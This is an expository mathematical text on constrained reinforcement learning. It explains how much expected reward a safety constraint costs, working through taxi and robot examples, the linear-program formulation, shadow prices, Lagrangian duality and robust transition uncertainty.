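The same argument works for each starting state separately. The set of safe policies may depend on the starting state, as it did for the two travellers at the junction, but it is always a subset of $\Pi$, so the best safe return from a state is at most the best return from that state. This holds even if no single safe policy is best from every state. An ordinary finite MDP always has one policy that is optimal from every state, but Lee and colleagues have to assume that their constrained problem has one.

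A policy can have the highest average return over the starting states and still behave badly in states that it never reaches. For example, a taxi that never visits the harbour loses no return by having a bad plan for the harbour, and a safe policy could easily earn more starting from there. The safe policy's return from the harbour should therefore be compared with the highest return that any policy could earn from there.

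Tightening a safety budget can't raise the best return a safe policy can earn, because every policy that meets a strict budget also meets a looser one. Suppose a taxi can drive carefully, for 50 a day with no collisions, or recklessly, for 80 a day with 0.4 expected collisions, or mix the two at random. Its best return is 50 a day with a budget of zero, 57.5 with a budget of 0.1, and 80 with a budget of 0.4 or more. Adding a second limit, such as one on how long passengers wait, can't raise the best return either. *CSPO* (2026), a training method for several costs at once, defines the feasible policies as those that meet every limit, so a new limit can only remove policies. *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) uses this fact to help bound how far a policy can miss its constraint.

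In any set of recorded runs, however small, the highest reward among runs with a cost of at most $d$ cannot fall as $d$ grows, because raising the limit keeps every run that was already allowed. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead plots the highest reward at each level of cost, using recorded runs of simulated robots, and its line sometimes falls as cost rises. The paper attributes this to the limited number of runs, but the line can also fall because each point leaves out runs with lower costs, which a budget would allow.

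### When the two optima are equal

If some reward-maximising policy is safe, the best safe policy earns as much expected reward as the best unrestricted policy, because the safe agent can follow that reward-maximising policy. Otherwise, the best safe policy earns strictly less.

A safety constraint doesn't lower the maximum expected reward if at least one reward-maximising policy is safe. For example, if two streets are equally quick and one passes a school, a taxi barred from the school street loses no time, even though the rule forbids some optimal policies. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a task, Car-Run, that comes close to this. A simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost if it crosses them or exceeds a speed limit. The task is so easy that the constraint barely limits the reward the agent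 can earn. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, built both "reward-aligned" test environments, where the reward-optimal policy is safe, and "reward-misaligned" ones, where it is unsafe.

The equality condition can fail if there is no best safe policy. Suppose the taxi must average strictly fewer than 0.4 collisions a day. It can earn arbitrarily close to 80 by driving recklessly on nearly every day. The supremum over safe policies is therefore 80, the same as the unrestricted optimum, but no safe policy earns 80. This problem doesn't arise in finite CMDPs if the budget is written with $\le$.

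When no reward-maximising policy meets an expected-cost budget, Fan and colleagues prove that every best safe policy uses the whole budget. Suppose that a best safe policy $\pi_C$ left some of it unused. The designer could mix in a small share of an unrestricted optimal policy $\pi^*$, which earns more, and the mixture would stay within budget as long as the share was at most

$$\frac{d - J_c(\pi_C)}{J_c(\pi^*) - J_c(\pi_C)}.$$

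The mixture would be safe and earn more than $\pi_C$, which is a contradiction. For a careful taxi with a budget of 0.1, the largest share of reckless days is $(0.1-0)/(0.4-0) = 1/4$, or one day in four.

The proof relies on mixing policies. If the taxi had to stick to one style of driving, the best safe policy with a budget of 0.1 would be to drive carefully, which earns 50 and uses none of the budget. Fan and his co-authors therefore warn that their result carries over to neural networks only if the network can represent a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal under the constraint. The subset argument doesn't need this condition and holds for any collection of policies, provided that the best safe policy and the best policy overall are both chosen from that collection.

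### Best, any and trained policies

A safe policy can earn more than every unsafe one. Suppose that two safe policies have returns of 6 and 4, and two unsafe policies have returns of 5 and −20. The best safe policy then earns more than the best unsafe one. People sometimes say that safe policies are not expected to outperform unsafe ones, which is a theorem if they mean that the safe optimum is at most the unrestricted optimum. The example is consistent with that theorem because the unrestricted optimum is the highest return of all policies, safe and unsafe, so both optima are 6. The best safe policy can beat every unsafe policy only if the two optima are equal.

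The claim is false if it is about any safe policy and any unsafe one. Change the 5 to 10:

| | Returns | Best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policies | 6 and 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Unsafe policies | 10 and −20 | 10 | −5 |

Both safe policies earn more than the bad unsafe policy but less than the best unsafe one. A safe policy picked at random therefore has an even chance of earning more than an unsafe policy picked at random.

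The safe average is higher here only because the two unsafe policies get equal weight. If people chose the better unsafe policy nine times out of ten, the average unsafe return would be $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 20 = 7$, above the safe average of 5. There is no natural way to choose these weights. Expected returns don't provide them, because each one in the table is an average over the runs of a single policy.

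Safe policies also vary widely in return. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with limits on speed, collisions and other hazards, notes that an agent within its safety budget can still increase its return by finding a more refined strategy. A safe policy's return can't exceed that of the best safe policy, but it may be far below it.

The claim can also be about trained agents, and then the theorem doesn't settle it. Suppose that training leaves the unrestricted agent $e_U$ below the unrestricted optimum and the safe agent $e_S$ below the safe optimum. The difference between their returns is

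$$J(\text{safe agent}) - J(\text{unrestricted agent}) = e_U - e_S - \text{price of safety}.$$

An agent's shortfall is the gap between its return and the best return possible under its restrictions, if any. The safe agent scores higher exactly when the unrestricted agent's shortfall is larger than the safe agent's shortfall plus the difference between the two optimal returns. Suppose the optimal return is 10 without the safety restriction and 8 with it, and training produces an unrestricted agent with a return of 6 and a safe agent with a return of 7.5. The shortfalls are 4 and 0.5, and the optima differ by 2, so the safe agent's return is 4 − 0.5 − 2 = 1.5 higher.

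In experiments, safer policies sometimes earn more reward and sometimes less. On a simulated Go1, a four-legged robot, *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that its own safety method had the highest reward and the fewest falls, while two other safety methods controlled falls only by giving up substantial reward. In navigation tasks, *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that two rival methods earned higher returns than its own but never produced a policy that met the constraint. An agent that violates the constraint can score above the safe optimum, which makes $e_S$ negative. Its score is not evidence that a policy can be safe without giving up reward, even if the agent was trained to be safe.

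### What the two sides must have in common

The theorem compares policies that earn the same reward in the same environment. Oh and colleagues tested agents with a filter that replaced unsafe actions. These agents matched or beat one of the baselines, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm with no explicit constraint. However, the SAC agent's episode ended as soon as it violated a safety condition, so it lost any reward it could have earned afterwards. Oh and colleagues note that this rule implicitly encourages the agent to be safe. Ending episodes this way is a common heuristic, and the experiment is a fair test against it, but it does not show what an agent could earn if it were allowed to continue after a violation.

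The agents being compared must also have the same information. Suppose one of two roads is icy, each with probability one half, and a trip earns 10 on the clear road and −10 on the icy one. Without an ice sensor, every policy has an expected return of 0. A safe agent with a sensor never takes the icy road and earns 10, which is more than the best unrestricted policy earns without a sensor. If both agents have the sensor, the best unrestricted policy also earns 10, so the safe agent has no advantage.

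The same problem arises with memory when agents see only part of their surroundings. If a safe agent remembers more than an unrestricted one, the difference in their returns reflects the extra memory as well as the safety constraint. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares the best constrained return in the full problem with the best in a simplified problem that uses only a history of length $l$. It bounds the loss by an approximation error $\delta(l)$ plus a term that depends on how much the designer tightens the budget. Tightening the budget by $\delta(l)$ ensures that policies that are safe in the simplified problem are also safe in the full one, and the whole bound then shrinks to zero as the history grows.

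Extra safety information can help an agent learn even when the agent could already work it out from what it observes. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents on Island Navigation, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. Every agent saw an image of the whole grid, and some also received the distance to the nearest water. The agents given the distance learned to reach the goal. A standard agent without it became so cautious after early penalties that it moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start and often never reached the goal. The image already shows how far away the water is, so both kinds of agent could in principle have followed the same policies. The standard agent scored low because optimisation failed to find a good policy, and the distance made such a policy easier to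 find.

Experiments violate the assumption of exact optimisation more often than any other. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) contains an unusually clear example. For one task, the cost limit was close to the average cost of TRPO, an algorithm with no constraint, so it ruled out almost nothing that TRPO was doing. The researchers therefore expected constrained agents to perform about as well as TRPO. Their own method reached the goal, but some of the other constrained methods performed much worse than TRPO. Since TRPO's policy had roughly the permitted cost, those methods lost reward mainly because they trained badly, not because safety required it.

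A constraint can also make training easier. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study an agent that must learn both the rewards and which actions are safe. Some unsafe actions have very unpredictable consequences, and an agent that rules them out has less randomness to average over when it estimates rewards. In a fixed problem where no safe policy has any randomness in its total reward, their bound on the reward lost during learning grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes, compared with roughly the square root of that number in the worst case. A safe agent could therefore end up closer to its own optimum than an unrestricted agent does to its own, but the bound measures loss against the best safe policy and does not compare the two agents.

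Finally, at least one safe policy must exist from the starting state, as Zuo and colleagues explicitly assume. If none exists, as when the car is already too close to the wall to stop, a training algorithm will still produce a policy with a score, but that policy will be unsafe.

### Trade-off or misconception?

Researchers who disagree about whether safety reduces reward are often making different comparisons. According to *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent obtains large rewards at a high risk of violating safety constraints. The evidence is a plot of the best recorded runs at each level of cost, so the claim is about the best policies, as estimated from data. It doesn't imply that riskier runs usually earn more, and it doesn't hold for tasks where the best policy is already safe. Lee and colleagues are more careful, writing that a weaker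 constraint allows "potentially the better performance".

Mani and colleagues complain that existing methods often train agents to follow overly conservative policies, which sacrifice performance for safety. They believe better safety information would avoid much of this loss. This is consistent with the subset argument, because a trained agent can lose far more reward than safety requires.

Oh and colleagues go furthest, and in the 2026 conference version of their paper they still call it a "common misconception" that safety filtering hinders the performance an agent can attain. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest safe set. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return when trained with such a filter, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within $\varepsilon$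 of the safe optimum. Write $V_{\text{exec}}$ for the return of that filtered policy, $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ for the safe optimum and $V^*$ for the unrestricted optimum, all from the same state. Combining their theorem with the subset argument gives

$$V^*_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon \le V_{\text{exec}} \le V^*_{\text{safe}} \le V^*.$$

Their result closes the gap between $V_{\text{exec}}$ and $V^*_{\text{safe}}$, but not the gap between $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ and $V^*$. For example, suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 by crossing a railway line that it must never enter, or 1 by staying on its own side. With a perfect filter, the robot learns to earn 1, which is $V^*_{\text{safe}}$, while $V^*$ is still 10.

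Oh and his co-authors are right that a good enough filter need not lose more reward than safety itself requires. They also call it a misconception that enforcing safety "inevitably limits the agent's attainable performance". They are correct if "inevitably" means in every environment, since in some environments the best safe policy earns as much as the best unrestricted one. But their theorem doesn't compare these two policies, so it can't show that this is true of any particular environment.

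## How much expected reward does a constraint take away?

The best safe policy never has a higher expected return than the best policy overall, and the gap between them can be anything from zero to nearly the whole return. In a finite constrained MDP with known transition probabilities, a designer can compute this gap exactly by solving a linear program with and without the safety constraint, then subtracting the safe optimum from the unrestricted one. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits.

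### The linear program

This program has one variable $x(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. It equals the occupancy measure from the previous section divided by $1-\gamma$, so the variables sum to the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1.

An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, which rules out most sets of counts. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the counts must satisfy a flow equation for every state:

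$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. On the right, $\mu(s)$ accounts for runs that start there, and the sum accounts for arrivals from other states or from $s$ itself. Each arrival happens one step after the action that led to it, hence the factor $\gamma$. The full program is

$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d.$$

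*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) converts a solution $x$ back into a policy with the formula $\pi(a \mid s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. Where the denominator is zero, the policy can choose any action, because the agent never reaches that state.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post by the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári, contains a proof that every solution of the program matches a policy and that no policy can do better by remembering its past. The visit counts of every policy satisfy the flow equations, even if the policy remembers its whole history. Conversely, if we compute a policy from any solution with the formula above, the solution's state totals satisfy the flow equations for that policy's own transition probabilities. Since $\gamma < 1$,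 only the policy's true visit counts satisfy those equations.

Working with action probabilities directly would be harder, because averaging two policies' action probabilities does not generally average their returns. Suppose an agent earns 1 for pressing two switches in a row, and its run ends as soon as it fails to press one. Ignoring discounting, an agent that always presses earns 1 and an agent that never presses earns 0. Averaging their probabilities gives an agent that presses each switch it reaches half the time, which earns 1/4 on average. Averaging their counts instead gives an agent that presses the first switch half the time and always presses the second when it gets there. This agent earns 1/2 on average, halfway between the original two.

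### Three speeds

Suppose a delivery robot faces the same situation at every step and chooses one of three speeds, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. If it always drives at the same speed, its total discounted reward and cost are 10 times the reward and cost per step.

| Speed | Reward per step | Cost per step | Return | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 1.7 | 0.5 | 17 | 5 |
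| Fast | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |

With one state, the only flow equation is that the three counts add up to 10, so the robot has 10 discounted steps to divide among the speeds. Without a budget, it always drives fast and earns 20.

Changing a slow step to a medium one adds 0.7 of reward for 0.5 of cost, or 1.4 per unit of cost. Changing a slow step to a fast one adds only 1 per unit. With a budget of $d = 3$, the robot should therefore use the whole budget on medium steps, which allows 6 medium steps and leaves 4 slow ones. Its return is $6 \times 1.7 + 4 \times 1 = 14.2$, and the price of safety is 5.8. By the formula for recovering a policy, the robot drives at medium speed with probability 60% and slowly with probability 40% at every step. A mix of slow and fast steps with the same cost would earn only 13.

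At $d = 8$, the robot can drive at medium speed all the time and still have 3 units of budget left. It uses them to switch 6 of its 10 steps from medium to fast. Each switch adds 0.3 reward and 0.5 cost, or 0.6 reward per unit of cost. The return is 18.8, which is 1.2 less than without the constraint.

### Each extra unit of budget is worth less

The robot gains less from extra budget at 8 than at 3 because it makes the best trades first. The same is true of every finite CMDP with an expected-cost budget. Write $J^*(d)$ for the safe optimum at budget $d$. Take the best counts $x_1$ for a budget $d_1$ and the best counts $x_2$ for a budget $d_2$, and average them with weights $w$ and $1-w$. The average satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to some policy. That policy's cost is at most $wd_1 + (1-w)d_2$ and its return is $wJ^*(d_1) + (1-w)J^*(d_2)$. The best policy for the averaged budget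 does at least as well:

$$J^*\big(wd_1 + (1-w)d_2\big) \ \ge\ wJ^*(d_1) + (1-w)J^*(d_2).$$

A function with this property is concave, meaning its graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. $J^*(d)$ is also non-decreasing, because a looser budget never lowers the safe optimum. Its slope is the shadow price $\lambda$, the extra return per unit of extra budget. At a corner of the graph, $\lambda$ can be any number between the slopes on either side.

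| Budget $d$ | Safe optimum | Price of safety | Shadow price $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.4 or more |
| 3 | 14.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 17 | 3 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| 8 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Because of concavity, the first cuts to the budget reduce return the least. Lowering the robot's budget from 10 to 8 loses 1.2 of return, while lowering it from 2 to 0 loses 2.8. Extrapolating from the current shadow price will therefore underestimate the loss from a stricter rule. For example, the shadow price at $d = 8$ is 0.6, which gives an estimated loss of 3 for cutting the budget to 3, but the actual loss is 4.6.

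Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the "price" of violating a constraint, and say that a high value means the agent sacrifices a lot of reward to reduce cost. This is true of the last unit of cost, but the total sacrifice can be small if the budget is only slightly below the unrestricted policy's expected cost. $\lambda$ also depends on the units of cost. If the designer multiplies every cost and the robot's original budget of 3 by 100, $\lambda$ falls from 1.4 to 0.014, but the constraint still takes away 5.8 units of expected reward.

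The same budget can take away very different amounts of expected reward at different discount factors. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the robot has 100 discounted steps instead of 10, so a budget of 3 is much stricter and allows only 6 medium steps in 100. The safe optimum is then 104.2 against an unrestricted optimum of 200, a loss of 95.8. If the budget grows to 30 along with the horizon, the robot goes back to its 60:40 mix and loses 58, the same loss per discounted step as before.

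### Bounding the price without solving the whole problem

A concave curve lies on or below any line that touches it. At budget $d$, the line has slope $\lambda$, so for any other budget $d'$,

$$J^*(d') \le J^*(d) + \lambda(d' - d).$$

Let $c^*$ be the expected cost of an unrestricted optimal policy, choosing the cheapest one if there are several. At a budget of $c^*$ that policy is allowed, so $J^*(c^*)$ is the unrestricted optimum. Setting $d' = c^*$ gives

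$$\text{price of safety} \ \le\ \lambda\,(c^* - d).$$

The robot's unrestricted policy has a cost of 10. At $d = 8$ the bound is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which equals the expected reward lost. At $d = 3$ the bound is $1.4 \times 7 = 9.8$, but the actual loss is 5.8, because the curve flattens between 3 and 10 while the line keeps rising with slope 1.4. The bound is exact only if the shadow price is constant from $d$ to $c^*$.

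A designer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can use any safe policy $\pi_s$ instead. Suppose its cost is $c_s \le d$ and its return is $J(\pi_s)$. Mixing it with the unrestricted optimal policy so that the cost comes to exactly $d$ gives a safe policy, and the safe optimum is at least as high as that policy's return. This means that

$$\text{price of safety} \ \le\ \frac{c^* - d}{c^* - c_s}\,\big(J^*(c^*) - J(\pi_s)\big).$$

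The bound is 7 at $d = 3$ and 2 at $d = 8$ when slow driving is the safe policy. It is tighter than the shadow-price bound at $d = 3$, and computing it requires only one known safe policy and the solution of the unconstrained problem.

### How high the shadow price can go

A shadow price can be very large. Suppose the robot has a fourth speed, "brisk", with a reward of 1.5 and a cost of 0.001 per step. Driving at this speed forever earns 15 at a total cost of 0.01. The safe optimum then rises from 10 to 15 as the budget rises from 0 to 0.01, so $\lambda$ is 500 in that range. Lowering the budget from 0.01 to 0 therefore reduces the safe optimum by 5, a quarter of the unrestricted optimum.

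This can't happen at a budget that some reasonably good policy meets with plenty of room to spare. Suppose that the policy $\pi_s$ has a cost of at most $d - \varphi$ for some slack $\varphi > 0$. Between budgets $d - \varphi$ and $d$, the safe optimum rises by at most $J^*(d) - J(\pi_s)$. Because the slope falls as the budget grows, the slope at $d$ is no steeper than the average slope over that interval:

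$$\lambda \ \le\ \frac{J^*(d) - J(\pi_s)}{\varphi}.$$

For the original three speeds, slow driving gives an upper bound on $\lambda$ of $4.2/3 = 1.4$ at $d = 3$, which is exact, and $8.8/8 = 1.1$ at $d = 8$, where the true value is 0.6. Even with the brisk speed added, $\lambda$ is at most about 2.2 at $d = 3$.

Slater's condition requires that some policy meet every constraint with room to spare. If costs are never negative, no policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition fails when the budget is zero. This argument therefore gives no upper limit on the shadow price when a designer writes hard safety as a zero budget.

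Bai and colleagues use the same condition to bound the loss from tightening a limit, which they do so that errors in learning don't push the agent over the real limit. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If the designer tightens the limit by $\kappa$, with $\kappa$ at most half of $\varphi$, the best safe policy's expected reward falls by at most $\kappa/\varphi$. This is because a mixture that gives the strictly safe policy a share $\kappa/\varphi$ and the old best policy the rest meets the tighter limit. Returns differ by at most 1, so the mixture loses at most $\kappa/\varphi$. They also show that the shadow prices of all the constraints sum to at most $2/\varphi$, where the 2 is needed because the tightening may use up half of the slack.

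For the three-speed robot, lowering the budget from 3 to 2.7 uses up a tenth of the slack that slow driving provides. Converted to the robot's scale of 0 to 20, the general bound allows a loss of up to 2, while the true loss is 0.42.

### Rules that break the curve

The argument for concavity relies on mixing policies, which designers may have good reasons to forbid. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that choosing at random what each visitor to a website sees raises questions of accountability and explainability, and that the same concern applies to self-driving cars.

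With a cost budget of 3, a robot that must pick one speed and keep it can only drive slowly. Its best return is 10, and the return lost to the constraint rises from 5.8 to 10. The extra loss of 4.2 comes from the ban on mixing speeds. The best safe return becomes a step function of the budget, jumping from 10 to 17 at a budget of 5 and to 20 at a budget of 10. Letting the robot change speed at a set time recovers most of the 4.2 without randomizing. If it drives at medium speed for eight steps and slowly after that, its cost is 2.85 and its return is 13.99.

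Constraints also make good policies harder to find. Szepesvári proves that checking whether any deterministic policy without memory meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. His proof uses a map of $N$ towns joined by one-way roads, on which the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. Such a policy earns a discounted total of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ only if it returns home every $N$ steps after visiting every other town once. Checking whether a policy can meet constraints that require this total therefore means checking whether such a round trip exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

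When a constraint limits the cost of the worst runs, tightening it can sharply reduce the expected return, even if the agent may randomise. Suppose one policy has a return of 0 and a cost of 0 in every run, another has a return of 1 and a cost of 20 in every run, and the agent chooses between them at random before each run. With an expected-cost budget of 10, it can use the costly policy in half of its runs, for an expected return of 0.5. If the limit of 10 applies instead to the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs, it can use the costly policy in only 2.5% of runs, for an expected return of 0.025. A tail limit of 20 would allow the costly policy in every run, so halving that limit takes away 97.5% of the expected return.

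### The Lagrangian

Another way to find the safe optimum is to let the agent go over budget but charge it $\lambda$ for every unit above $d$, and pay it $\lambda$ for every unit it leaves unused. Here $\lambda$ can be any charge of zero or more. The agent's score is then the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

A safe policy has $J_c(\pi) \le d$, so its score is at least its return. For every charge, the best score any policy can reach is therefore an upper bound on the safe optimum. The dual problem is to find the charge that gives the lowest bound.

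For the robot at $d = 3$, always driving at one speed scores $10 + 3\lambda$ if slow, $17 - 2\lambda$ if medium and $20 - 7\lambda$ if fast, where $\lambda$ is the charge. The highest of these three scores is 20 at $\lambda = 0$, 15 at $\lambda = 1$ and 16 at $\lambda = 2$. It reaches its minimum, 14.2, at $\lambda = 1.4$. That minimum equals the safe optimum, and the charge of 1.4 is the shadow price. At this charge slow and medium driving score the same, so a fixed penalty would not make the robot choose the 60:40 mix.

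The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the safe optimum. In a finite CMDP with at least one safe policy, the gap is zero because the problem is a linear program. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that it is also zero for continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and the force it applies. They assume that the states and actions lie in closed and bounded sets, all rewards and constraint signals are bounded, Slater's condition holds, and the agent may use any randomised policy.

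The proof by Paternain and colleagues can be pictured on a graph of the safe optimum against the budget. For each $\lambda$, the upper bound is the height at $d$ of the lowest line of slope $\lambda$ that stays on or above the curve. If the curve is concave, one of these lines touches it at $d$, and the gap is zero. If the curve dips at $d$ below a straight line joining points on either side, all of these lines pass above it at $d$, and a gap remains. Paternain and colleagues show that the curve is concave by averaging discounted frequencies, as in the finite case. A standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the gap is zero.

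They tested the theorem on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach its goal. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each penalty, the duality gap fell to effectively zero. With a single approximate learning step per penalty, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it ends up near zero. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge.

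A zero gap does not guarantee that training will settle on a good policy. Paternain and colleagues prove that the upper bound approaches the safe optimum, up to approximation errors, as the algorithm adjusts the charge. But the policy can keep jumping. For example, the three-speed robot always drives at medium speed and breaks the budget of 3 when the charge is just below 1.4, but always drives slowly when it is just above. In a similar one-state simulation, Szepesvári found that the policy settled if the charge adjusted faster than the policy, and swung between extremes if the charge adjusted more slowly.

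#### Policies that a network can represent

A neural network may be unable to represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues assume that it can approximate any policy so closely that, in each state, the action probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. They prove that the normalised frequencies then differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and conclude that the dual value falls below the true safe optimum by at most

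$$(B_0 + \lambda B)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ bounds the reward, $B$ bounds the constraint signals, and $\lambda$ is the sum of the shadow prices in a slightly tighter problem.

This formula works for returns multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts them on a per-step scale. The paper states it for ordinary discounted returns, which need a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step on a narrow path and nothing once it steps off, and its network always gives at least a 0.5% probability to stepping off. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With no binding constraint and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula bounds the loss at 1, but the robot loses about 33, as its return falls from 100 to about 67. The extra factor raises the bound to 100, which is correct but loose.

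The qualitative conclusion still holds, because the loss goes to zero as the network becomes more expressive. In the bridge experiment, coarser policies had larger gaps, and with the coarsest, the agent could not learn a successful policy. Paternain and his co-authors also acknowledge that many networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such networks can't approximate every policy, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

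### When the environment is uncertain

So far, the transition probabilities have been fixed. A designer who knows only a range for them may want the highest worst-case return among policies that meet the constraint throughout that range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the duality gap can then be greater than zero.

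The example has two states, which we can call a workbench and a cooling station. A robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the workbench, and the constraint sets a minimum discounted number of steps at the cooling station. At the workbench, the robot either stays or tries to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the robot always returns after one step at the cooling station. The discount factor is 0.5.

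If attempts to leave usually succeed, the robot loses more working time, so its worst-case return is calculated with a success rate of 0.75. The robot cools less when attempts usually fail, so the constraint is checked with a rate of 0.25. Ma and his co-authors report a gap of 21/22 with a minimum of 1 discounted cooling step, but no policy can meet that minimum, because even a robot that always tries to leave is guaranteed only 2/9 of a discounted step.

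The example works with a minimum of 1/9. The robot must then try to leave with probability 8/17, or about 47%, and its worst-case return is 1.70. The same formulas give a dual value of about 1.727, so the gap is 3/110, or about 0.027. This is much smaller than the reported figure but still proves the paper's claim.

The gap depends on which policies the designer allows. Ma and colleagues note that other researchers proved in 2024 that a different set of policies has no gap. In this example, the robot can close the gap by remembering a single coin toss. Before starting, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to always or never try to leave. Its guaranteed cooling is half of 2/9, which exactly meets the minimum, and its worst-case return is 1.727.

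If the transition probabilities were known, a memoryless policy could match this robot's counts. Here it would have to try to leave with probability 42% to match the return at a success rate of 0.75, but 47% to match the cooling at a success rate of 0.25, so it can't match both.

Without the coin, the curve of safe optima is not concave, and the shadow-price bound can fail. The best policy with no constraint stays at the workbench forever and earns 2. Requiring a minimum cooling of 1/9 reduces this by 0.30. At that minimum, the safe optimum falls by 2.43 per unit of extra cooling required. The unconstrained policy misses the minimum by 1/9, so the bound would put the loss at no more than $2.43/9 = 0.27$, but the actual loss is 0.30.

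## When does the reward alone make the safe policy the best one?

If accidents reduce the agent's reward, a reward-maximising policy may already be safe. In that case, adding a safety constraint doesn't lower the expected reward. For example, a wrecked taxi can't earn any more fares, so avoiding wrecks helps to maximise fares even without a constraint.

### A crash that ends the reward

Suppose a car chooses between two speeds at every step. Driving fast earns 2 per step but has a 20% chance of a crash, after which the car earns nothing more. Driving slowly earns 1 per step and never causes a crash. If safety means zero probability of crashing, the best safe policy is to drive slowly forever, which has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

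A car that always drives fast is still on the road at step $t$ with probability $0.8^t$. If it also collects its reward on the step when it crashes, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 2\,(0.8\gamma)^t = \frac{2}{1-0.8\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Slow | Fast | Price of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.1 | 0 |
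| 0.99 | 100 | 9.6 | 0 |

No mix of the two speeds beats the better one, because an ordinary finite MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe policy therefore achieves the optimal return, but with $\gamma = 0.5$ its return is 40% below the optimum.

The switch at $\gamma = 5/6$ follows from comparing the gain and expected loss from a single fast step. Driving fast for one step gains 1 immediately but has a 20% chance of losing the future reward from slow driving, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that future reward is worth 9, so the expected loss is 1.8, more than the gain. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 1, so the expected loss is only 0.2. The gain and expected loss are equal when the future reward is worth 5, which happens at $\gamma = 5/6$.

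The agent has less reason to be careful when accidents are rare. If the chance of a crash is 1% instead of 20%, the future must be worth 100 before slow driving earns more than fast driving, so $\gamma$ must be above about 0.99. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with this lower crash chance, the fast car earns 18.3 and the slow car still earns 10.

The result also depends on the crash ending the agent's reward. If the owner immediately replaces a wrecked car, fast driving earns $2/(1-\gamma)$, twice as much as slow driving at every discount factor. The same is true if a crash injures a pedestrian but leaves the car drivable.

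Adding the same constant to every driving reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer subtracts 2 from every reward the car receives while driving, so that fast driving earns 0 per step and slow driving earns −1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, slow driving now has a return of −10 and fast driving has a return of 0. Fast driving is now better at every discount factor, although the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed. A crash now spares the car future negative rewards. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) warn designers in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that penalties during a run can teach an agent to end the run as soon as possible.

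### Adding a penalty for the crash

A designer can make up for a short-sighted agent by charging it a penalty $P$ when it crashes. With the original rewards, a fast step then earns $2 - 0.2P$ on average. At $\gamma = 0.5$, slow driving is better when

$$\frac{2-0.2P}{0.6} < 2,$$

which means that $P$ must exceed 4. In general, slow driving is best when the penalty and the lost future are together worth more than 5. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the lost future is worth 1, and the penalty has to supply the rest.

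The slow car never incurs the penalty, so its score is 2 whether $P$ is 5 or 5,000. The penalty changes which policy has the highest score, but on the original reward fast driving still earns 3.3 and slow driving 2, so the safe policy still gives up 1.3.

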